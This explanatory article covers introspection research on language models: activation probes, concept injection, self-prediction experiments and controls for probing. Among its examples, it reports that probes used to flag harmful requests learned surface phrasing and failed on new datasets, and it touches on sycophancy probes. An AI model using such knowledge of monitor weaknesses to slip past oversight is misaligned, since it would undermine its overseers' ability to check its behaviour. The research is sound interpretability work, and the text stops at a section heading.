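# Introspection in Language Models: What Probes of Their Internal States Show During Text Generation

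## How language models generate text and how probes read them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. After further training, it can generate answers to questions, code and, when prompted, descriptions of itself. Researchers working on introspection study whether these descriptions draw on the model's internal states or only on what people have written about minds and machines.

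Much of the evidence on introspection in language models comes from the numbers a model computes while it writes, all of which researchers can record and change. From the recordings, they have recovered information about words the model had not yet written and about whether its answer would be correct. In other experiments, they changed the numbers and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran well-known experiments of this kind at the AI company Anthropic, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likened them to neurosurgery. Whether such results show that a system built to predict text also monitors itself, as some people conclude, depends a good deal on how the model generates text.

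### From a prompt to the next word

A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A table lists a set of numbers for each token, in a fixed order, called the token's embedding. The word "bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or loans.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

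A layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It adds to it. A recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes this as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. The final activation is therefore the embedding plus everything that the layers have contributed along the way. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and for this picture they usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) and their *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Information that an early layer has added can stay in the sum for many layers, where later layers can use it and researchers can find it.

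Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, the only step inside the network that moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. All three are lists of numbers, which the layer gets by multiplying activations by fixed matrices. It compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. In "Anna closed the book because she was tired", this lets the activation at "she" take on information about Anna. Attention never uses information from later tokens. The rest of what the layer adds comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

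After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the last token by one more fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function, which also produces the attention weights, turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

where o_i is the logit of token i. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software then samples: it draws one token at random with these probabilities, or in "greedy" decoding simply takes the top one. It appends the token to the text, feeds it back in as input, and repeats until a special stop token comes up.

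A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, followed by training that optimizes it for human or AI preferences between answers. Post-training also shapes how an assistant talks about itself, so a model may describe its states differently afterward even if they have hardly changed.

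### Two routes from an earlier state to a later statement

Suppose a model has written a paragraph, and a user then asks what it had in mind while writing. The model's state at the earlier tokens can affect the answer in two ways, which Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put in notation. Let h_i^ℓ be the activation at token i after layer ℓ, L the last layer, p_i the output probabilities and x_{i+1} the next token. Then the routes are

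- through stored activations: h_i^ℓ → h_j^{ℓ+1}, for any later token j
- through the text: h_i^L → p_i → x_{i+1} → h_{i+1}^0

A model's internal state at one token can affect later tokens by two routes. The first is attention: the software keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory (the key-value cache), and the model uses them directly when it processes later tokens. The second is through the output. The state changes the probabilities for the next token, and the software selects one token and feeds it back to the first layer as ordinary input.

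The text route carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, per token for a vocabulary of 100,000, while an activation holds thousands of numbers. The attention route is also limited, because it only carries information from lower layers to higher ones. A result that emerges in layer 40 at one token can reach layer 41 and above at later tokens, but not layer 10. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two facts in sequence. Sometimes the model had found the first fact in too late a layer to look up the second. Feeding the late activation back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 percent of those failures.

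An ordinary model has no such feedback, so it must write the intermediate result down. This is one way to understand chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. *Turbo Connection* (2026) treats chain of thought as a way to send information from high layers back to low ones, one token at a time.

A model that answers from the text alone uses only what any reader could see, but stored activations might give it information that a reader lacks. For a report to count as introspection, Lindsey therefore requires, among other conditions, that the internal state's influence on the report not pass through the model's sampled output.

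The routes are hard to tell apart in ordinary use because the text and the model's weights together determine every stored activation. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the key-value cache from six small models and had them recompute everything from scratch at each step. Under greedy decoding, the models produced the same 30 tokens as with the cache. Anyone with a copy of the model could therefore, in principle, reconstruct its earlier states from the transcript. To tell the routes apart, researchers have to change the activations without changing the text.

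### Reading an activation with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately, while the language model's own weights stay frozen. They run the model on many texts for which they know some property y, for instance whether a statement is true. They record the activation h at one layer, often at the last token, and fit the probe to predict y from h. A linear probe has the form

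p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights for each class and b one constant for each class. With two classes this amounts to logistic regression. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, explain why they keep the probe so simple. A more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy with complicated boundaries that match no single direction in the activations, whereas a linear one succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the classes. When a probe can recover a property in this way, the property is decodable.

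A cruder recipe needs only averages. It takes the mean activation of each class and subtracts one from the other:

v = mean(h | class 1) − mean(h | class 0)

The score of a new activation is then the dot product h·v, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses this score to rank a model's attempts at problems, with passing and failing attempts as the two classes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) turns the score into a yes or no by setting a threshold halfway between the two class means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can do better when the means are a poor guide to the difference between the classes, since it learns from every example and not only from the means.

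A made-up case with activations of just two numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model gave right answers with activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and wrong answers with (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 3). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so v = (3, −1), and an activation (h₁, h₂) scores 3h₁ − h₂. The midpoint between the means, (2.5, 1.5), scores 6, and that is the threshold. Then six new answers come in, which played no part in computing v:

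| Activation | Score | Probe's prediction | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 12 | right | right |
| (4, 1) | 11 | right | right |
| (3, 2) | 7 | right | wrong |
| (2, 1) | 5 | wrong | right |
| (1, 1) | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| (0, 2) | −2 | wrong | wrong |

The probe classifies four of the six correctly. It can also be written in the softmax form above, with weights (3, −1) and constant −6 for the class "right" and zeros for the class "wrong". A score of 11 then gives a 0.99 probability that the answer is right, and a score of 5 gives a probability of 0.27.

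Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would reach. For two equally common classes, chance is 50 percent. Rubin and colleagues ask which of nine sentences they have altered, so chance is one in nine, or 11.1 percent. Many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In the table, a right answer scores higher than a wrong one in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 5 against 7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

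Goel and colleagues gave models chains of arithmetic in which an earlier answer was either correct or wrong without being flagged, and probed for the error. At the embedding of the last token, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 because attention had not yet carried any information from the earlier answer to that token. A single layer raised the AUROC by 0.38 to 0.41, and the best probe for each model exceeded 0.98.

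### Changing an activation, and reading one without a probe

A direction that serves for reading also serves for writing. In concept injection, which many papers call steering, researchers first make a concept vector, usually by subtraction. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Rubin and colleagues put a word into the phrase "Here is a word:", average the activations over that word's tokens, and subtract the corresponding average for 99 other words. The researchers then scale the vector to length one and add it while the model processes the text:

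h → h + a·r·v

v is the unit vector, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and a is the strength. A strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. Rubin and colleagues mainly use a strength of 4 in their experiments.

In the made-up example, scaling (3, −1) to unit length gives about (0.95, −0.32), and the six original activations have a median length of about 3.4. Injection at strength 1 moves the wrong answer at (1, 2) to roughly (4.2, 0.9). Its score on the original scale rises from 1 to 11.7, well above the threshold. Every later layer now works with the changed numbers, although the text is unchanged.

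Injecting a concept vector gives the model a past activation that the text does not account for, which ordinary conversation cannot do. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) fix the first exchange of a conversation in advance, add the vector only while the model processes that exchange, and remove it before they ask the model whether it detects an injection. The text is the same with and without the injection, and the vector is no longer being added when the model processes the question, so any difference in the answer has to come through the activations stored from the first exchange.

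The logit lens needs no separate training, because it uses the model's own output layer. It takes an activation from the middle of the stack and treats it as though it were the final one:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before its output. The result is a ranking of the tokens that the activation favours at that depth. If "Paris" jumps from hundredth place to first at layer 14, van Duijn and colleagues suggest, that layer probably retrieved the fact.

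The logit lens often gives gibberish in early layers, where activations are not yet in the format the output layer uses. On one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The tuned lens addresses this by training a small translation into the output layer's format for each layer. A newer method, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates how a small change at a given layer shifts the model's output at that token and later ones, and uses the average across a thousand prompts as the translation. Its rankings therefore also include words the model is disposed to produce later.

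Researchers use all of these instruments from outside the model, and the model may not use the information they detect. Goel and colleagues planted errors in arithmetic chains, and their probes detected them almost perfectly. When the researchers asked the same models to rate their confidence, the ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable. Even if the ratings had followed the probe, the activation might have encoded only that an earlier line contained a mistake, which is a fact about the text rather than the model. Finding information with a probe therefore leaves open whether the model can access it as information about itself.

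## What has to be shown before a model is called introspective

A language model can give a convincing account of its own thinking without drawing on any record of it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. The training data contain many descriptions like this by human writers, so imitation is by far the most likely explanation.

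Researchers therefore want some connection between a model's description of its internal state and the state itself. They disagree about what kind of connection is needed, and four proposals vary in strictness.

Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition is the least demanding. It counts a self-report as introspective if the report accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model's account of writing the poem fails this test because it probably comes from human writing and not from the model's state. The definition allows any causal route, including one through text the model has already written.

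Lindsey rules that route out and sets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its architecture.
- **Internality.** The influence does not pass through the model's sampled output. A model with an injected obsession may recognize it after a few sentences, as any reader would, and that does not count.
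- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the state as a state of its own before or while it reports it.

To illustrate the last criterion, suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about and stimulate whatever makes it say "love". The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then supplies the last word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the model recognized the thought before it produced the word.

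Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not show metacognitive representation directly. The indirect evidence comes from asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. Pushing the model toward the word "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes", so some further step has to turn the unusual internal state into an answer about that state.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that yields information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited effort could learn everything. A model would meet the definition if it could state something that an outsider could find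 out only with a probe that takes much more computation.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that introspection requires this kind of privileged access, but say it also requires second-order computation. A report such as "my answer was a guess" has to come from an internal state that represents something about another internal state.

### Guessing the temperature

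The definitions come apart over a simple case, in which a model guesses its own sampling temperature. Temperature is a setting of the software that draws each token. It divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i = exp(o_i / T) / Σ_j exp(o_j / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token had a probability of 67 percent, which rises to 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 56 percent at 1.5. Text therefore becomes less predictable and odder as the temperature rises. The software divides the logits by the temperature after the last layer, so the temperature can't affect the activations until the software has picked a token and fed it back to the model.

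When Comșa and Shanahan directly asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants, reflect on what the sentence suggested about its temperature, and finish with HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains, remarked on its unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. They offered the examples to clarify a concept and did not measure how often such guesses are right.

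Song and colleagues object with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and says they have a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but nobody would call it introspection.

Song and colleagues also ran the test on four newer models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second study, they gave the prompt and the finished sentence to other models and asked them what the temperature had been. The model that had written the sentence did no better than the others, and none did better than chance.

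Chance-level accuracy is a problem for the example under any definition, since even the lightweight one requires accurate reports. It also makes the comparison between models less informative, because no model had an advantage over the others. The model that wrote the text could in principle have had one, because its stored activations contain its own predictions for each token, and a run of tokens it had ranked low would be evidence of a high temperature. Song and colleagues found no sign that the models used this information.

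Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could reason in a hidden monologue, so users would see only its conclusion. Song and colleagues reply that hiding the reasoning changes little, because an outsider could still prompt the model for a sentence and judge it in the same way.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) offers a more promising case for privileged access. It defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that do not follow from its training data. To test for this, it measures whether a model predicts its own behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior.

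Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 questions about its own behavior. In a typical question, they asked the model to suppose it had been given the words "Near the summits of Mount" to complete, and to name the second character of its reply. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They then tested the model on kinds of prompts that were absent from this training. They did not allow any chain of thought. For comparison, they trained a different model on the same facts about the first one.

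| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage. A lack of training data does not explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further questions about itself. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time, which suggests that it was not just relying on a stored self-description.

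A model did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts, with 74.5 percent accuracy to GPT-4o's 76.5 percent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, with one layer working out "Fuji" and a later layer reading off the second letter. This would explain the failures on long outputs, because a film review is too long to work out this way before the first word of the answer.

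Self-simulation is also the main reason to doubt that self-prediction amounts to introspection. Singh and colleagues grant that a self-simulating model has privileged access, since an outsider cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But a simulated answer such as "Fuji" represents a mountain, and nothing in the process needs to represent the fact that the model would give that answer. Lindsey would likewise call such cases self-modeling or self-simulation, and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

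Whether a model has privileged access also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. An outsider who can run the model could give it the original prompt and read the answer, which takes about the same compute as asking the hypothetical question. Under Song and colleagues' definition, that outsider easily outperforms the model's own prediction. Binder and colleagues concede that, in practice, nobody needs to ask a model what it would do when they can run it and see.

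A model may also be good at predicting itself because of similarity rather than introspection. Song and others, whom Lindsey cites, found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. They found no further advantage when a model predicted itself, once they had accounted for this similarity.

Later studies have not settled whether models have privileged access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations helped a third model predict its behavior more than explanations from other model families did, even when those other models were stronger. This also held for the Gemma 3 models, which have no private reasoning text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models explained their own internal features better than more capable models could. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds privileged access in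 frontier models.

By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behavior from a record of their past behavior, and their predictions correlated with what they did at 0.19 on average. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, accordingly lists privileged access as a hypothesis.

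The tasks differ enough that both sets of results could be right. A model may have an advantage over other models in describing its own internal features but none in predicting its own behavior from a written record. Singh and colleagues add that the first advantage is unsurprising, because a model already computes in the format of its own activations, while any other model has to translate them. The advantage would then be real, but it would come from the architecture and would not require a special faculty for looking inward.

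### Why a correct report may not come from self-monitoring

All of a transformer's answers depend on its hidden states. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare what is missing in such cases to reflection in programming languages, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, in addition to using the values as any program does.

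They then imagine a model with a very simple detector, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm, or length, of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. Concept injection often increases this norm.

The made-up activations from the probing example show how well this rule could work. The six original activations have lengths between 1 and 5. Injection at strength 4 adds a vector of length about 13.5, four times that of a typical activation, and brings all six to lengths between 13 and 19. With a threshold of 10, the rule is right on all twelve trials. Another model, which reports an injection because it represents its own processing as disturbed, would give the same twelve answers. Any score that researchers compute from the answers will be the same for both models, however many trials they run, as long as the norm is large on exactly the trials with an injection.

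The rule would also pass Lindsey's indirect test, because it gives a yes-or-no answer about the injection through an extra step that the injected concept does not supply. But that step is a comparison between two numbers, and it is hard to see why it should count as recognizing a thought.

To distinguish a threshold rule from a genuine monitor, researchers need cases where activation length does not indicate whether a concept was injected. They could inject a concept and shrink the activation back to its old length, or find ordinary text that produces unusually long activations. The threshold rule fails in both cases, and a genuine monitor should not. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a related control in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. Three models had to identify which of ten positions had received a concept vector, and their average accuracy ranged from 44 to 66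 percent. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The size of the change therefore does not explain the result on its own. A detector for changes in particular directions still could, and it need not represent anything about the model's own processing either.

Singh and colleagues name two further signs of a real monitor. If its supposed content is "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to different kinds of disturbance. The rest of the model should also use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer. In an example they borrow from the philosophy of representation, a bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but calling it a representation of temperature adds little unless something uses it to stand in for the temperature. They admit they have no direct test for second-order computation,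 partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

Researchers can already examine whether a report and the behavior it describes have a common cause. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) did this with models that had learned simple preferences from making decisions. In the models whose self-reports were faithful, the preferences appeared in the same part of the network as the apparent machinery for the report. The method can distinguish groups of models but cannot yet assess an individual one. It also provides evidence about whether a report is grounded, and a grounded report can still lack a second-order state.

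### What philosophers mean by self-knowledge

People may not always meet the second-order condition when they know their own minds. Singh and colleagues describe two families of philosophical views, and their own requirement fits only one.

In one family of theories, people know their mental states by having further states about them. Inner-sense theorists such as David Armstrong and William Lycan model this on perception, with something like a scanner directed at the mind. David Rosenthal instead proposes a higher-order thought, so that someone who is afraid also has a thought that they are afraid. To count as introspective on these theories, a language model would need some counterpart of the scanner or the higher-order thought, and an accurate report is weak evidence that it has either.

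The other family of accounts treats self-knowledge as more indirect. On Peter Carruthers's inferential account, people work out their own attitudes with the same abilities they use to interpret others. This fits a good deal of psychology, including Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's finding that people often explain their own behavior incorrectly. Comșa and Shanahan place their definition of introspection in this family. On this view, a model that correctly inferred its sampling temperature from its own prose would be doing roughly what people do. It would be no objection that an outsider could infer the temperature equally well, because the account gives people little privileged access to their own minds.

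According to transparency accounts, such as Alex Byrne's, a person answers "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. Asked whether she believes that the shop is open, she thinks about its opening hours and not about her mind. A language model can do this easily. Asked whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France, it can retrieve the capital of France and say yes. Self-simulation looks much the same, since the model answers a question about what it would say by working out what to say. Someone who accepts transparency as an account of human self-knowledge therefore has less reason to dismiss Binder and colleagues' result as mere simulation.

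Introspection is easier to attribute to a model under inferential and transparency accounts than under inner sense and higher-order thought accounts. Singh and colleagues say they aim for the stronger notion because they think claims of emergent introspective awareness suggest it.

Comșa and Shanahan call their definition of introspection lightweight, and Lindsey claims only a limited, functional form of awareness. Singh and colleagues grant that these researchers never promised the stronger notion, but object that functional success does not justify the richer reading that a term like "introspective awareness" suggests. Zou and colleagues defend the functional side. They count detecting an anomaly that arose inside the model as introspective access, provided that the report is grounded and internal and does not simply translate the change into an answer.

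The dispute over whether a model is introspective is partly about the word and partly about mechanism. The mechanism matters in practice because a detector tuned to one side effect of injection will fail when that side effect is absent. Its success in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model's other statements about itself can be trusted.

However, examining the mechanism may not always settle whether a model is introspecting. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* considers an animal that has learned to call out when it sees red. When it calls out at a red apple, it may be responding to the apple or to a representation of its own experience of red. If one internal state can represent both, there may be no sharp line between the two responses.

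### Five claims to keep apart

"Introspection" is a broad term, so it helps to ask which of five narrower claims an experiment supports. Suppose a model has just given a wrong answer and its activations carry some information about the error.

| Claim | What it means in this case | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | The activations contain information about the error | A probe predicts errors on new examples |
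| Used | The model's later computation depends on that information | Changing it in the activations changes what the model does next |
| Private | An outsider with the same inputs, outputs and effort could not detect the error as reliably | The model beats outside predictors |
| Second-order | Some internal state represents the error as a fact about the model's own answer or processing | The state follows that fact when simpler cues point elsewhere, and other parts of the model use it accordingly |
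| Reported | What the model says about its answer depends on the information | Changing the information while the text stays the same changes the self-report |

Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can hold without another. Information can be encoded and go unreported. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), probes detected changes to activations that the models themselves could not report above chance. Lindsey notes that people who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspect, so a model might also have a second-order state that it never reports. A self-report can vary with an internal state and still describe it wrongly, so accuracy needs a separate check.

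None of the five claims entails that a model is conscious. Comșa and Shanahan distinguish the cognitive process that produces a self-report from what it is like, if anything, to be in the reported state, and they address only the process. Second-order representation is the most relevant to consciousness, because higher-order theories treat it as necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. Theories that tie consciousness to biology may treat it as irrelevant. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses what is going on in their own mind without any experience of looking inward. A model that satisfies all five claims could also lack that experience, or have no experience at all.

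## What a successful probe shows and which controls it needs

Probes give direct evidence only for the weakest of these claims, that a model's activations encode some piece of information. Even for this claim, a high score can mislead, because the probe is itself a trained model and may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model being probed. Researchers probing older language models for grammar worked through most of these problems around 2020, and introspection research has adopted their controls. Work from 2025 and 2026 has found faults in some of those controls.

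### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

A typical grammar probe labels each word with its part of speech. When it labels "dog" as a noun, the activation may encode the part of speech, or it may encode only the word "dog", which the probe learned to label as a noun from its training examples. Activations usually preserve the identity of the word, so a flexible enough probe with enough examples could learn almost any labelling this way.

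Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing words and memorizing. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, the results were:

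| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real labels. But the large multilayer probe does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, did not consistently help.

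Selectivity depends on the probe's size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid tuning that size by hand by measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.15 bits at 90 percent, 1 bit at 50 percent and 6.6 bits at 1 percent.

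Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so in one version of the method the two train it as they go. Alice sends a small first batch without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that batch, use it for the next batch, and retrain on everything sent so far. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in batch i+1)

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i batches. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe finds it early and the rest is cheap. If the probe has to memorize each word separately, new words stay expensive.

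Voita and Titov's probe of the same ELMo layer reached 97.5 percent accuracy on the real labels and 91.9 percent on the random ones. The description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. For the word embeddings below that layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but the description length was still shorter for the real ones.

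Control tasks assume that a representation cannot encode random labels, so only the probe can learn them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. The objection seems right because the labels depend on the identity of the word, which the activation does encode, so selectivity partly measures how easily a probe can recognize words. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends considering a probe's accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can game either one alone.

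Introspection studies more often use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across examples. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe for altered sentences on an untrained network, and it scored 37.2 percent with the real labels but 11.3 percent, about chance, with shuffled ones. Shuffling guards against some mistakes in the procedure, but it can't replace a control task. Because the shuffled labels are random for each example rather than for each word, memorizing the training set doesn't help on new examples, so even a probe that memorizes everything should score at chance.

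### Whether the text would have been enough

A probe may also track something that is only correlated with the property of interest. An input-only baseline tests for this by predicting the same labels from the text or its input embeddings. Laubrock probed models for information about who had written a text and used four such baselines, based on short sequences of characters, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average input embedding.

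Text-only baselines can perform almost as well as probes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a sycophancy probe on Gemma 3 12B outperformed a classifier that used only word frequencies by 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC. On Llama 3.1 8B, the margin was 0.03 to 0.08.

Even when a simple baseline performs nearly as well as a probe, the two may rely on different cues, so researchers also test the probe on data where the cues change. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that detect harmful requests. On new examples from the same datasets, the probes exceeded 98 percent accuracy, and a simple classifier based on words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 percent. On other datasets, the probes' accuracy often collapsed. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4 percent to 0.5 percent, classifying nearly every harmful request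 as harmless.

Wang and colleagues then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still classified about four in five of these as harmful. When paraphrasing changed the form too, the probe classified 96 percent correctly. It had learned the phrasing of the requests in its training data. A probe learns whatever separates its training classes most easily, which here was phrasing, so Llama may still represent harm. Not all probes fail this way. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe trained on synthetic conversations clearly outperformed a word-frequency classifier on separate evaluation datasets.

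A fair baseline needs access to the same text as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. The probes beat a word-frequency classifier only modestly before the chain of thought and by a wide margin after it. But the classifier used only information in the prompt, while the later probes also had access to the model's written reasoning, which might reveal the decision without a probe.

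The strength of the baseline also matters. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 2,000 stories and probed them for the type of event to come, such as a change in a relationship. The probes beat a guess based on how common each type was for at least four events ahead. The researchers also used a separate embedding model to embed the story so far and trained predictors on those embeddings. The probes reliably beat these predictors only for the next event. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, also include the activations of other language models among their baselines.

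When a simple probe beats a text baseline, the result shows that the probe can extract the information more easily from the activations than that baseline can from the text. It does not show that the text lacks the information, because the text and the model's weights together determine the activations.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear probe predicts whether a model's answers are right. On 1,000 new answers, half of them right, the probe is correct 90 percent of the time. A text-only baseline reaches 86 percent, and a probe trained on shuffled labels reaches 50 percent.

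With shuffled labels, the probe scores 50 percent, the same as guessing, so this control reveals no fault in the procedure. With the real labels, the probe scores 90 percent and the text-only baseline scores 86 percent. The activations therefore add 4 of the probe's 40 points above chance, which reduces the number of errors in 1,000 examples from 140 to 100.

Whether those 4 points could be luck depends on the answers that the two predictors classify differently. Suppose the counts are:

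| | Baseline correct | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correct | 830 | 70 |
| Probe wrong | 30 | 70 |

The predictors disagree on 100 answers, and the probe is right on 70 of them. If they were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten thousand tests. If the whole test had only 100 answers in the same proportions, the accuracies would still be 90 and 86 percent, but the split would be 7 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

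With the larger test set, one can conclude that the activations encode whether the answer is right, and that this probe predicts it somewhat more accurately than this text baseline does. A better text classifier might close the gap. A claim of privileged access would rest on a 4-point advantage over one rather weak baseline, and the scores don't show whether the model uses the information or could report it.

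### Choosing among many probes

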